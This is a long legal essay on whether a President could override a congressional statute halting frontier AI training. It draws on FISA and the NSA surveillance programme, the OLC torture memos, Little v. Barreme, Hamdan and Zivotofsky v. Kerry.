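Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after Senator Frank Church's committee found that intelligence agencies had spied for decades on civil rights leaders, antiwar protesters and other Americans. To tap a line inside the United States for foreign intelligence, agents must usually get an order from a special court by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve a tap and apply to the court afterwards. Anyone who conducts electronic surveillance on the government's behalf "except as authorized by statute" commits a crime.

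The exclusivity clause makes FISA and the older law on criminal wiretaps the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. The House had voted for "exclusive statutory means", which might have left room for the President to conduct surveillance on his own constitutional authority. The members who negotiated the final text dropped "statutory". In their report they quoted Jackson's description of category three and wrote that they intended it to apply, though they acknowledged that the Supreme Court might decide otherwise.

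The Act also lets the President order surveillance without the court's approval for 15 days after a declaration of war. The negotiators thought this would give Congress time to consider amending the Act.

President George W. Bush signed the first authorization for the NSA programme on October 4, 2001, and renewed it about every 45 days. As the government later described it, the NSA intercepted communications between the United States and other countries when it had reason to believe that one party was connected with al-Qaeda. The agency also collected records of calls and emails in bulk, which the government did not admit until years later. Until 2003 the White House allowed only one OLC lawyer, deputy John Yoo, to know about the programme, and he wrote the opinions approving it. He reasoned that FISA should not be read to restrict the President's national security surveillance, because it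 contained no clear statement that Congress meant it to.

The Office of Legal Counsel later rejected Yoo's reading of FISA. In *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009), Steven Bradbury, who then ran the office, called it "problematic and questionable" because FISA refers expressly to the President's authority. A statute halting AI training would defeat the same argument in court if it named the President. In 2001, however, Yoo's argument had to satisfy only the few people who knew the surveillance programme existed.

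### The Justice Department's two arguments

The government defended the programme publicly in January 2006, a month after the *New York Times* revealed it. By then its lawyers had a better argument than Yoo's. The Justice Department's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) relied mainly on the authorization of military force that Congress had passed three days after the September 11 attacks, which allowed the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The lawyers reasoned that commanders have always intercepted enemy messages, and that President Wilson had done so in 1917 under an equally general authorization. They concluded that Congress had approved interception without mentioning it, and that the surveillance was therefore "authorized by statute", as FISA required.

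The government's best precedent was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). A statute forbids the government to detain a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". Although the 2001 authorization for the use of military force did not mention detention, five justices held that it allowed the government to hold an American accused of fighting for the Taliban.

FISA was harder to get around than the detention statute because it had an exclusivity clause and a 15-day rule for wartime. The lawyers answered that the Congress of 1978 could not stop a later Congress from authorizing surveillance by other means. They read the 15-day rule as a stopgap and pointed out that it applied only to declared wars, which the United States has not fought since 1945. These answers are possible but strained. A Congress that allowed 15 days after a declaration of war is unlikely to have expected a general authorization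 of force to allow unlimited time. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales admitted that members of Congress had told the administration that a specific amendment would be "difficult, if not impossible" to obtain. He later explained that Congress could not have passed one without exposing the programme. In June 2006, five months after the paper appeared, the Supreme Court declined in *Hamdan* to read the authorization of force as overriding statutory limits on military trials.

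As a fallback, the lawyers argued that FISA was unconstitutional "as applied", meaning it was valid in general but could not bind the President in this war. They said that directing a military campaign is the core of the commander's power, and that a commander cannot direct a campaign without finding the enemy. Bush had decided that FISA's procedures were too slow. If the Act forbade the surveillance, the lawyers argued, it would prevent him from carrying out his duty to defend the country.

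The administration's lawyers also used the constitutional claim to support their argument about the 2001 authorization. Under the rule of constitutional avoidance, a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways should prefer the reading that raises no serious constitutional doubt. A President's lawyers therefore need only make a preclusive power plausible enough for a judge to prefer a narrow reading, not prove that the power exists. The rule would help a President most if Congress worded the halt vaguely, and hardly at all if the text allowed only one reading.

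As authority, the department quoted a 2002 opinion by the appeals court that Congress created for FISA cases. The court took for granted that the President has inherent power to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without a warrant, and wrote that if so, FISA "could not encroach" on it. But the earlier decisions it relied on concerned surveillance carried out before FISA existed. They show what a President may do when Congress is silent, Jackson's category two, but not that the power survives a prohibition. The department also quoted Griffin Bell, President Carter's Attorney General, who had testified that the FISA bill did not take away the President's constitutional power. It left out Bell's further statement that Carter, by offering the legislation, was agreeing to follow its procedure.

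The paper is most useful to supporters of a halt where its lawyers explained why *Youngstown* did not apply. They wrote that Truman had tried to control a domestic industry that made equipment for the troops, and that the Constitution gives authority over the domestic economy mainly to Congress. The NSA, by contrast, was spying on the enemy and was not regulating "domestic activity that might incidentally aid the war effort". A private laboratory's training run is domestic activity of this kind. The lawyers also noted that Truman's government had conceded in its brief that a statute prohibiting the seizure would have been controlling.

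The Justice Department also had to deal with Robert Jackson's earlier opinions. As Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had approved the training of British pilots at American airfields and written that the President has some military powers "with which Congress cannot interfere". In 1940, however, he had concluded that a statute prevented Roosevelt from sending certain armed vessels to Britain. The department reconciled the two opinions by distinguishing war material, which Congress may control, from the methods of fighting an enemy. Under that distinction, a President would have to argue that an AI model is a method of fighting even before its training is complete.

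### The memorandum on torture

The other part of the theory began when the CIA asked how far its interrogators could go. A 1994 statute makes it a federal crime for anyone acting with official authority outside the United States to inflict severe pain or suffering on a prisoner. On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed a memorandum, largely drafted by Yoo, on that statute. They defined severe physical pain as pain of the intensity that accompanies organ failure or death. Without mentioning *Youngstown* anywhere in the memorandum, they then argued that the definition might not matter, because Congress could not regulate the interrogation of enemy combatants, just as it could not direct troop movements on the battlefield.

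Lawyers in the Justice Department's OLC made the same comparison repeatedly. In an April 2002 memorandum, Patrick Philbin applied it to a bill on military commissions, the special courts in which the armed forces try enemies. In a March 2003 memorandum, Yoo told the Pentagon that federal laws against assault, maiming, war crimes and torture did not cover authorized military interrogations, and that applying them would conflict with the President's sole command.

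Military lawyers objected to the theory. One wrote that, under it, any statute was unconstitutional if it prohibited something the President considered essential to waging war. He doubted that the theory would succeed in American courts or any international forum (emptywheel, *The JAG Dismisses the Unitary Executive*, 2008).

The August 2002 memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who had headed OLC since October 2003, withdrew it that month. OLC issued a replacement in December with a less extreme definition of torture. According to Gilman's *Standing Up to the Commander in Chief*, the replacement omitted the analysis of presidential power on the ground that the President had forbidden torture anyway. OLC therefore withdrew its claim about presidential power without saying that it was wrong.

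On January 15, 2009, five days before Bush left office, Bradbury wrote that the assertions in five opinions from 2002 and 2003 were "not sustainable", and that the Office of Legal Counsel had not relied on them since 2003. But he kept a narrower claim, that Congress may not "unduly constrain or inhibit" the President's decisions about military missions, and that a generally valid law may raise serious constitutional problems if it frustrates the President's essential duties in a particular case. He also left the 2006 defence of the NSA programme in place.

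A President resisting a halt could therefore accept that Congress may regulate AI training and argue only that this halt went too far in this war. That argument would be easier to defend than Yoo's absolute version, but the President would have to prove facts, such as what the model could do for the armed forces and why they could not manage without it. Dehn (2011), in *The Commander-in-Chief and the Necessities of War*, wrote that the next administration had largely abandoned claims of plenary power, while lawyers continued to argue about what the 2001 authorization allowed.

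### Yoo's constitutional case

Yoo was a law professor at Berkeley before and after his time in government. He started from a point most lawyers accept, that Congress could not pass an Act ordering a battalion to attack a particular hill. Prisoners may reveal where the enemy is, and a commander uses that information to decide where to send the battalion. Yoo concluded that questioning prisoners is as much a part of command as the attack itself.

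OLC made its fullest argument from the Constitution's text in a Justice Department memorandum of March 13, 2002, on handing prisoners over to other countries. OLC argued that Article II gives command to one person, while Article I gives Congress a list of particular powers, and that any military power not on the list stays with the President. Because the list does not specifically mention captured enemy soldiers, OLC concluded that the President alone decides how to treat them.

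OLC had to read two of Congress's listed powers narrowly to reach its conclusion. It said that the power to make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces covers only the discipline of American troops, and that the Captures Clause, which lets Congress make rules about "Captures on Land and Water", covers ships and other property but not people.

The argument from structure is better. One person can decide faster than two chambers, keep a secret, and change plans when the enemy does something unexpected. Alexander Hamilton gave similar reasons in the *Federalist* for a single executive who would direct war. OLC added that "an unbroken chain of historical practice" confirmed the President's exclusive power.

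Bradbury's disavowal is damaging because he examined the constitutional text and the history himself. He found that Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces lets it set standards for treating prisoners. He had "substantial doubts" about limiting the Captures Clause to property, since the Continental Congress had legislated about captured people as well as captured ships. In 1814 Chief Justice Marshall cited an Act on the care of prisoners of war while deciding what the President could do without Congress. Bradbury concluded that OLC's own historical survey contained several examples of Congress legislating about captured soldiers.

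Even if Yoo was right, his theory would not clearly protect a training programme. He had argued as a scholar that Congress's real check on a President's war is its control of money, which implies that Congress may decline to pay for a military model. OLC's comparison to troop movements works best for decisions commanders make during combat. A training run that takes months looks more like procurement, which Congress controls. The comparison is closer when the forces retrain a model they already use against an enemy, because the result affects the next attack.

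### Barron and Lederman's reply

The most thorough answer to Yoo is *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), which David Barron and Martin Lederman published in two parts in the *Harvard Law Review*. Barron and Lederman, law professors at Harvard and Georgetown, had both worked at OLC. In their introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Barron & Lederman on Exclusive Article II Powers*, they asked whether a preclusive war power comes from the founding generation, from a tradition that grew up later, or only from the belief that the world has changed. A President would probably use the last basis to defend AI training, since neither the founders nor later Congresses had to deal with anything like it.

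Barron and Lederman found little historical support for the power over the conduct of war that OLC claimed. Congress has regulated how the armed forces fight as well as their size and organization, and Presidents generally accepted the limits as legitimate. Executive lawyers claimed exclusive power more often after the Second World War.

In his *Youngstown* dissent, Vinson cited Washington's calling out of the militia in Pennsylvania as a precedent for presidential action. Washington acted under a 1792 statute that let the President use the militia against this kind of rebellion only after a federal judge had certified that the courts and marshals could not enforce the law. Justice James Wilson supplied the certificate in August 1794, and before sending troops Washington also issued the proclamation that the Act required. Congress had made a military decision depend on a finding by someone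 outside the executive branch, and Washington complied.

Some examples support the executive branch's position, though they tend to concern smaller matters. The 2006 paper quotes an 1860 opinion by Attorney General Jeremiah Black about the assignment of one army engineer, Captain Montgomery Meigs, whom Congress had named in a statute to supervise work on Washington's water supply. Black claimed preclusive power for the President, advising President Buchanan that Congress could not take away his right to decide which officer performed which duty, and that he could treat the provision as a recommendation.

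Barron and Lederman concede that history does not settle the constitutional question. Presidents may have complied with limits they thought invalid because the limits hindered them little, as George H. W. Bush may have done with the test moratorium. A long record of compliance still counts against a President under Frankfurter's "gloss" test.

### The *Flying Fish*

Their leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which Clark relied on in *Youngstown*. On February 9, 1799, during the undeclared naval war, Congress passed an Act suspending trade with France and its colonies. Section 5 allowed the President to instruct naval commanders to stop American ships they suspected of illegal trade, and to seize any that were "bound or sailing *to*" a French port.

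The restriction was inconvenient, because a ship could also break the embargo by carrying cargo from a French port. When President John Adams's navy secretary sent the Act to his captains, he added instructions to make sure that American ships "bound to *or from*" French ports did not escape, including those sailing under Danish or other foreign papers.

On December 2, 1799, the frigates *Boston* and *General Greene* captured the *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola. The ship had delivered dry goods from the Danish island of St Thomas to Jérémie, a port under French rule, and was carrying coffee back. Its papers were Danish, but its master spoke English like an American and had worked for years on American ships. Captain George Little of the *Boston* suspected the papers were false and sent the ship to Boston as an American ship trading with the enemy.

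The ship turned out to be neutral, owned by a Prussian who lived on St Thomas. The district court returned the ship and cargo but refused him damages. The circuit court awarded him $8,504, because the ship had been sailing from a French port and Little would have had no right to seize it even if it had been American. Little appealed to the Supreme Court.

Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had at first thought the President's instructions should excuse Captain Little from paying damages, even if they could not make the capture lawful, because Little had obeyed orders, as military officers must. Marshall changed his mind after hearing his colleagues. Congress had authorized the navy to seize certain ships, but not ships sailing from French ports. The instructions could not, he wrote, "legalize an act which without those instructions would have been a plain trespass". Little had to pay,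 though Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

The Justice Department argued in 2006 that *Little* was narrower than critics of the NSA programme supposed. It said the Act covered only American merchant ships, so Marshall did not have to decide whether Congress could restrict an attack on an enemy. It also said Congress had been regulating foreign commerce, a power the Constitution expressly assigns to it. These distinctions are fair and limit what *Little* proves about interrogation or combat. But a halt on private training would also regulate commerce by American companies, so the department's reading supports Congress there.

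### What remains to the President

Barron and Lederman accept that there are limits on how far Congress can control the President as commander-in-chief. They find good support for a preclusive power of superintendence, meaning that Congress may not give command of the forces to someone the President cannot direct. They also leave the President broad authority to act when Congress has said nothing.

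The President's superintendence of the military affects how Congress could design a halt on AI training inside the government. If Congress prohibits the Defense Department from training models above a certain size, the President remains at the top of the chain of command and has to obey the law like everyone below. If Congress lets an independent board give orders to military officers, the President could argue that Congress has created a rival commander. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the board decide only whether a training run exceeds the legal limit and having the President give the order to stop.

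Saikrishna Prakash's *Regulating the Commander in Chief* noted that the Bybee memorandum had revived a question scholars had long ignored, and set out several theories of how the powers of Congress and the commander in chief fit together. In later work, Prakash went further than Barron and Lederman and argued that Congress can regulate military operations themselves, even though he takes a broad view of executive power in other fields. Michael Stokes Paulsen's view is closer to Yoo's. He thinks Congress decides whether to go to war and the President decides how to fight it, each largely independently of the other.

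Under either Prakash's view or Barron and Lederman's, Congress could halt training in private laboratories and in the armed forces. Paulsen's view would strengthen the President's case for continuing to train military models, particularly during a war that Congress had authorized. It would offer less support for continuing training at a private company in peacetime, when there is no military campaign to conduct.

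### How the programmes ended

Lawyers inside the administration forced the first change in the surveillance programme. When Goldsmith and his colleague Philbin reviewed Yoo's opinions in 2003 and 2004, they concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis. The Attorney General certified each renewal as lawful, and the next was due on March 11, 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey, who refused to sign. On the evening of March 10, Gonzales, then White House counsel, and the President's chief of staff went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign, but he also refused.

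Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the Attorney General's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush then agreed to change the programme. The interceptions continued, but the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk until the FISA court approved a new version of that collection in July.

The public did not learn of the interceptions until December 2005, when the *New York Times* published a story it had held for about a year at the administration's request. Lawyers and members of Congress could then compare the programme with the statute. In January 2007 Gonzales announced that a FISA court judge had issued orders covering the surveillance and that Bush would not renew the programme.

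The American Civil Liberties Union had sued on January 17, 2006, for a group of journalists, scholars and lawyers who often spoke with people abroad. Two days later the ACLU (2006) rejected the Justice Department's paper and again asked Gonzales to appoint a special counsel. In August Judge Anna Diggs Taylor, in Detroit, ruled that the programme violated FISA and the Constitution and ordered it to stop. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed her by two votes to one in July 2007 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They feared that the NSA was listening to them but could not prove it, because the state secrets doctrine let the government withhold the evidence. Only the dissenting judge reached the merits, and he thought the programme had violated FISA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

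One plaintiff, an Islamic charity in Oregon called Al-Haramain, did have evidence, because in 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave its lawyers a classified document that apparently recorded surveillance of their calls. The courts would not let the lawyers use the document, but they assembled enough public evidence for a judge in San Francisco to rule in 2010 that the government had broken the law. An appeals court threw out the damages in 2012 because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from that kind of claim. Congress could avoid the same result with a halt by stating expressly in the statute that people may sue the United States for violating it.

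In July 2008, Congress amended FISA to let the FISA court approve general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad, without an order for each target. This made much of what Bush had wanted lawful. Congress prevailed on who sets the rules, but it gave up much of the protection it had enacted in 1978. It also answered the argument from the 2001 authorization by providing that only an express statutory authorization could add another means of surveillance. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision for restrictions on companies.

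The interrogation programme shrank in stages. In December 2005 Congress passed Senator John McCain's amendment banning cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners. Bush signed it but stated that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as Commander in Chief. He acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons in September 2006, and President Obama closed the programme in January 2009. Gilman points out that no court ever decided whether a President has the constitutional power to override the limits on interrogation.

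### Secrecy and a classified training run

FISA had almost everything a careful drafter would put in a statute halting AI training, including criminal penalties, an emergency procedure, a rule for wartime and an exclusivity clause. The NSA's warrantless surveillance programme still ran for more than four years. The administration's legal position was weak enough that its own lawyers abandoned parts of it when they finally read it, but until then hardly anyone could object. The White House had even refused to show Yoo's opinions to the NSA's lawyers.

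Congress was also poorly placed to scrutinise the programme. The administration briefed a few congressional leaders more than a dozen times, but they could not discuss what they heard with staff or most colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme without expert help, and kept a copy of the letter in a safe.

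A President could handle a classified training run in the same way. OLC might write a secret opinion that the halt did not apply to work for a military campaign, and the Defense Department might show it to a few officials and a contractor. The run would be harder to hide from its own staff than a wiretap, since it would need engineers, a large data centre and a lot of electricity. But outsiders would have even less chance of establishing standing to sue. The ACLU's clients could claim that the NSA was probably listening to them, whereas people whom a model might later endanger would have trouble showing that training it had caused them a concrete personal injury.

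The companies would also look at what happened to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA. FISA's related provisions protect a company that receives a written certification from the Attorney General that the law requires no warrant. In 2008 Congress went further and required courts to dismiss suits against companies that had received written assurances that the President had authorized the programme and that it was lawful. Judges then dismissed dozens of cases. Interrogators received similar protection in 2009, when Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute officers who had relied in good faith on OLC's advice. A laboratory with a letter from the White House might therefore expect never to pay, unlike Captain Little, who had to wait for Congress to reimburse him.

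A statute halting training could state that no assurance from the President or Attorney General excuses a violation, although a later Congress could still forgive one. It could also require the Justice Department to give the intelligence committees, within a few days, any opinion concluding that the halt does not apply to a project, and to let cleared committee lawyers read it. In March 2004, Comey had leverage because the programme needed a senior official's signature every few weeks. The statute could require a similar certificate, with a copy to Congress, for military training under a waiver. An official who thought the work unlawful would then have a regular opportunity to refuse.

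## Hamdan and Zivotofsky: one President loses to a statute and another wins

Most of the lawsuits over Bush's surveillance programme ended before a court decided whether he could override a statute. But the Supreme Court decided two other cases in which a President's policy conflicted with a statute. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it stopped Bush from trying an enemy prisoner under rules that broke the military's own legal code. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it allowed the State Department to ignore a law about passports. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with the majority and applied Jackson's categories in both cases, so the results probably differed more because of the powers at stake than because of a change in framework.

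### The military commissions

On November 13, 2001, Bush ordered trials by military commission for foreigners he suspected of terrorism. That month an Afghan militia captured Salim Ahmed Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, and handed him to American forces. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism* that the military took him to Guantánamo Bay in 2002, and that more than a year passed before Bush declared him eligible for trial. Prosecutors took another year to charge him with conspiracy.

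Under the commission's rules, the presiding officer could close part of the trial and keep Hamdan and his civilian lawyer from ever learning what evidence the prosecution had presented there. The officer could also admit hearsay and coerced statements. Hamdan sued, arguing among other things that a defendant must be able to see and hear the evidence against him, according to the Supreme Court's summary in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. A district judge stopped the trial, an appeals court allowed it, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Hamdan on June 29, 2006. Chief Justice Roberts did not take part because he had sat on the appeals court panel that ruled against Hamdan.

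Justice John Paul Stevens's main opinion relied on the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the 1950 statute that governs courts-martial, the armed forces' ordinary trials. Article 36 of the Code let the President write rules for commissions, but those rules could not conflict with the Code and had to match court-martial rules "insofar as practicable". Bush had formally found that the rules of civilian criminal trials would be impracticable, but he had made no such finding about court-martial rules, and Stevens saw nothing in the record to support one. Article 21 preserved commissions for offences under the law of war, and Stevens concluded that the commissions themselves had to obey that law, including the Geneva Conventions' requirement of a "regularly constituted court".

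The word "practicable" gave Bush something like a waiver, and he lost partly because he had not made the finding it required. A President who claimed a waiver from a halt on AI training would likewise need to make the specific finding the waiver required and have some evidence for it.

The government also argued that Congress had approved the commissions when it authorized military force in September 2001. That argument had worked for detention in *Hamdi* because the justices considered holding captured fighters a fundamental part of waging war. But the lead opinion also said that a state of war is not "a blank check for the President", and it gave the prisoner a right to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. The argument failed in *Hamdan* because Congress had already written specific rules. A President who described frontier training as part of a war Congress had authorized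 would face the same objection. Training a model at home is also much further from traditional warfare than holding captured fighters.

### The footnote and Kennedy's concurrence

Stevens dealt with the President's constitutional powers in a footnote, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month* (2006). He wrote that even if a President could set up military commissions when Congress was silent, the President "may not disregard limitations" that Congress has imposed "in proper exercise of its own war powers". He cited Jackson's third category and noted that the government did not argue otherwise.

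In January 2006 the Justice Department told the public that Congress could not limit the President's wartime surveillance. The government did not make the same claim about military trials in the Supreme Court a few months later, which suggests its lawyers doubted it would succeed. But this also means the justices rejected a theory nobody had argued to them. A future President could add that the footnote protects only a "proper" exercise of Congress's powers, and that a halt on military AI training is not one.

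Kennedy wrote separately and called Jackson's three categories the "proper framework". He reasoned that if the President had exceeded the limits in the Code, the case fell in the third category. He emphasized that Congress had a long tradition of legislating about military justice. A President's lawyers would point out that no such tradition exists for AI. They would have more difficulty explaining why Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces should depend on how often Congress has used it on a given subject.

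Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, put the commissions in category one because he thought both the 2001 authorization and Article 21 had approved them. In a passage in Princeton University's *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, an edition of the case for students, he asked where the Court got "the authority – or the audacity" to contradict the President about military necessity. He also warned of "dangerous implications" for future commanders in chief. But his dissent relied on reading the statutes as permission, not on a presidential power to override them, so a President facing a clearly worded halt could make little use of that argument.

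Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that nothing prevented the President from asking Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush asked, and on October 17, 2006, less than four months after the ruling, he signed the Military Commissions Act. The act authorized the commissions and exempted them from several court-martial rules. In 2008, a commission under the new law convicted Hamdan of supporting terrorism and acquitted him of conspiracy.

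The President therefore got most of what he wanted, but he got it from Congress. His fellow Republicans controlled both houses in 2006. A Congress that had recently passed a halt over the President's objection would probably be slower to repeal it, unless a war or a rival's model changed enough votes.

### Medellín and the President's order to state courts

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Bush lost a foreign affairs case even though no Act of Congress expressly prohibited his action. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to reconsider his case and about 50 others, and in 2005 Bush told state courts to comply.

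The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas did not have to obey Bush's order. Roberts accepted that Bush had compelling diplomatic reasons, but the treaties involved were not enforceable in American courts on their own, and only Congress could make them so. Because the Senate had approved the treaties on that understanding, Roberts put the order in category three. A President's promise to give an ally a new AI model under a defence agreement would not release a laboratory from a statutory halt either.

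### The passport statute

Since 1948, American Presidents had declined to say which country Jerusalem belonged to, and the State Department listed only "Jerusalem" as the birthplace on passports of citizens born there. In 2002 Congress ordered the Secretary of State to write "Israel" instead if the citizen asked. President Bush signed the law but said that this provision, if mandatory, would interfere with his authority to speak for the country and to decide which foreign states to recognize. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem to American parents the next month. His parents sued when the embassy refused to list his birthplace as Israel.

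The courts took twelve years to decide the case. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the dispute was a "political question" that judges should leave to the other branches. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), six justices held that the State Department could disregard the statute when issuing passports, and Kennedy wrote for five of them.

The government conceded that it was in category three, so Kennedy consulted several sources to decide whether the President's power to recognize foreign states was both "exclusive" and "conclusive".

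He started with the text of the Constitution, which does not mention recognition but, in Article II, tells the President to "receive Ambassadors and other public Ministers". Leading international lawyers of the founding period thought receiving an ambassador amounted to recognizing the government that sent him. The President also negotiates treaties and sends ambassadors abroad, which are other ways of recognizing a state, and Congress cannot do any of these things without him.

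Kennedy also concluded that the nation must speak "with one voice" about recognition, because foreign governments have to know whether the United States will receive their ambassadors and whether they can sue in its courts. He found the President better placed than Congress to hold secret talks and act decisively.

Justice Kennedy admitted that no earlier case settled the question, because the precedents concerned conflicts with states or courts, not Congress. But several contained helpful statements, including one from 1964 that recognition is "exclusively a function of the Executive".

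The history was mixed, though Kennedy thought most of it favoured the President. Washington recognized the revolutionary government of France in 1793 without consulting Congress. In 1818 the House defeated a bill by its Speaker, Henry Clay, to pay for a minister to what is now Argentina before President Monroe was ready to recognize it. When President Carter recognized the People's Republic of China in 1979, Senator Jacob Javits told the Senate that Congress had no authority to restore official relations with Taiwan. But Andrew Jackson and Abraham Lincoln both sought Congress's agreement before recognizing new states. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, also cited a 1934 statute directing the President to recognize the independence of the Philippines.

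After finding the power exclusive, Kennedy still had to show that the statute infringed it. He conceded that listing a birthplace in a passport is not an act of recognition, but reasoned that Congress may not make the President contradict his own position in an official document. Congress could still express its disagreement by refusing to confirm an ambassador, imposing an embargo or even declaring war.

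The dissenters had the stronger argument on this last point. Scalia noted that an earlier statute already required the State Department to let people born in Taiwan list "Taiwan" as their birthplace, and that the Department published a disclaimer saying the United States did not recognize Taiwan as a country. The Department could have done the same for Jerusalem. Roberts observed that an embargo or a declaration of war would contradict a President's recognition policy far more sharply than a line in a passport, yet Kennedy accepted that Congress could do either.

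A President's decision eventually changed the passports. President Trump recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital in 2017, and in October 2020 Zivotofsky, by then 18, received a passport that listed Israel as his birthplace.

### The wider power that the Court refused

The government had asked for much more, claiming "exclusive authority to conduct diplomatic relations" and most other powers over foreign affairs. It relied on *Curtiss-Wright*, which described the President as the nation's "sole organ". Kennedy declined to endorse "that unbounded power". He pointed out that *Curtiss-Wright* concerned a power that Congress had given the President, so the Court in that case had no reason to decide what a President could do against Congress's will. Citing *Youngstown* and *Little v. Barreme*, he wrote that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic matters. He listed regulating foreign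 commerce and making rules for the armed forces among Congress's powers.

Thomas cast the sixth vote on a broader theory. He thought the Vesting Clause gives the President every foreign-affairs power that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere, and he found that none of Congress's listed powers covered passports. Even this theory would not clearly help a President who defied a halt, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress powers over commerce and the armed forces.

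In his dissent, Roberts stressed that the result was unprecedented and objected to the majority's use of history. In *Medellín*, the Court had said that Congress's past acquiescence matters when Congress has not legislated, but not when a President claims a power to disregard a statute. Kennedy had counted acquiescence in the President's favour anyway. If he was right, Frankfurter's "gloss" can now help a President in category three as well as in category two.

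### Goldsmith's warning

Jack Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the torture memorandum as head of OLC, argued on the day of the decision that it would matter most outside the courts. In *Why Zivotofsky Is a Significant Victory for the Executive Branch* (2015), he wrote that Kennedy had limited his holding to recognition but not his reasoning. Arguments from unity, secrecy and speed apply to much of foreign policy. Executive-branch lawyers had used them for decades with only scattered judicial remarks for support, and could now cite a Supreme Court case in which a President had won against a statute.

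Goldsmith developed the point that November in *Zivotofsky II as Precedent in the Executive Branch* (2015). Judges rarely hear disputes between Congress and the President over foreign affairs, but government lawyers deal with them constantly and have reasons to read a favourable case broadly. He noted that the three dissenters, Roberts, Scalia and Samuel Alito, had all once given legal advice to a President, and he thought this was not a coincidence.

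A dispute over the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, fits his prediction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021), a statute required the administration to give Congress 120 days' notice before telling the other members that the United States was leaving. In May 2020 Trump had the withdrawal notice sent without waiting. In September OLC defended him in the Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), concluding that the waiting period interfered with his exclusive authority to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. No court reviewed that opinion before the withdrawal took effect in November.

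According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, the executive branch does not appear to have claimed exclusive power over leaving treaties before this opinion. That is decent evidence for Goldsmith, but not conclusive, because government lawyers had claimed exclusive power over diplomacy long before *Zivotofsky*. A larger conflict could arise over NATO. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 forbids the President to withdraw from the alliance without the Senate's consent or an Act of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2026). OLC's 2020 position implies that this prohibition is invalid.

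Other scholars read *Zivotofsky* as a small victory for the President that might even strengthen Congress. Harrington (2017), in *Zivotofsky II and National Security Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb*, reports that the law professor Michael Glennon saw nothing in the case that would make a President more likely to win disputes that don't involve the recognition power. Another professor, Michael Dorf, thought people might come to remember it as a limit on exclusive presidential power. Martin Lederman, writing on Just Security, suggested that the Court had not ruled more simply that the President controls American diplomacy because there may not have been five justices willing to say so.

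Harrington thinks that these readings underestimate the case. In 1989 Kennedy wrote that a President prevails over a statute only where "explicit text" gives the President exclusive control. In 2015 he accepted a power that the text never mentions, and Harrington thinks the practical arguments were the main reason. Harrington expects government lawyers to use similar arguments about covert action, surveillance and captured enemies. Lederman agreed in another post on Just Security that the practical argument had decided the case. He found the argument from the Constitution's structure weak, because if the President's power were not exclusive, Congress could recognize a country by passing a law over the President's veto.

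Glennon is probably right that judges would read *Zivotofsky* narrowly, and Goldsmith is probably right that the President's own lawyers would read it broadly. Whether the case threatens a halt on AI training therefore depends on who decides first. A judge could cite Kennedy's repeated statements that the ruling covers only recognition. OLC could quote his remarks about secrecy and speed in a secret opinion about a classified training run, with no opposing lawyer to respond.

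### The test applied to frontier training

A court following these cases would first ask whether Congress had forbidden the President's order to continue training. If it had, the President would have to identify a particular power in Article II and show that text, precedent, practice and the need for a single decision-maker made it exclusive. The court would also ask what powers Congress has over the same subject, and whether the statute takes over the President's decision or only limits the President's means of carrying out a policy.

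The cases do not settle whether a court should first ask about Congress's power or the President's, and the order can affect the result. In *Hamdan* the Court relied on limits that Congress had properly set. Harrington argues that the justices should likewise have started *Zivotofsky* by asking whether Congress could regulate passports, and upheld the statute if it could. Kennedy started with the President's power instead. For a private laboratory the order makes little difference, because Congress plainly has power over the company and the President has no comparable power. The order could matter for a model that the armed forces train themselves, because Congress and the President both have serious claims to authority there.

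The President's lawyers might argue that the text supports them more than it did in *Zivotofsky*, since Article II expressly makes the President Commander in Chief and never mentions recognition. But Kennedy linked the Reception Clause to recognition because receiving an ambassador was already a way of recognizing a government. Commanding an army was not a way of producing its weapons, and supply, as Jackson noted, belongs to Congress. The Vesting Clause would add little, because Kennedy declined to decide whether it supported the President even on recognition.

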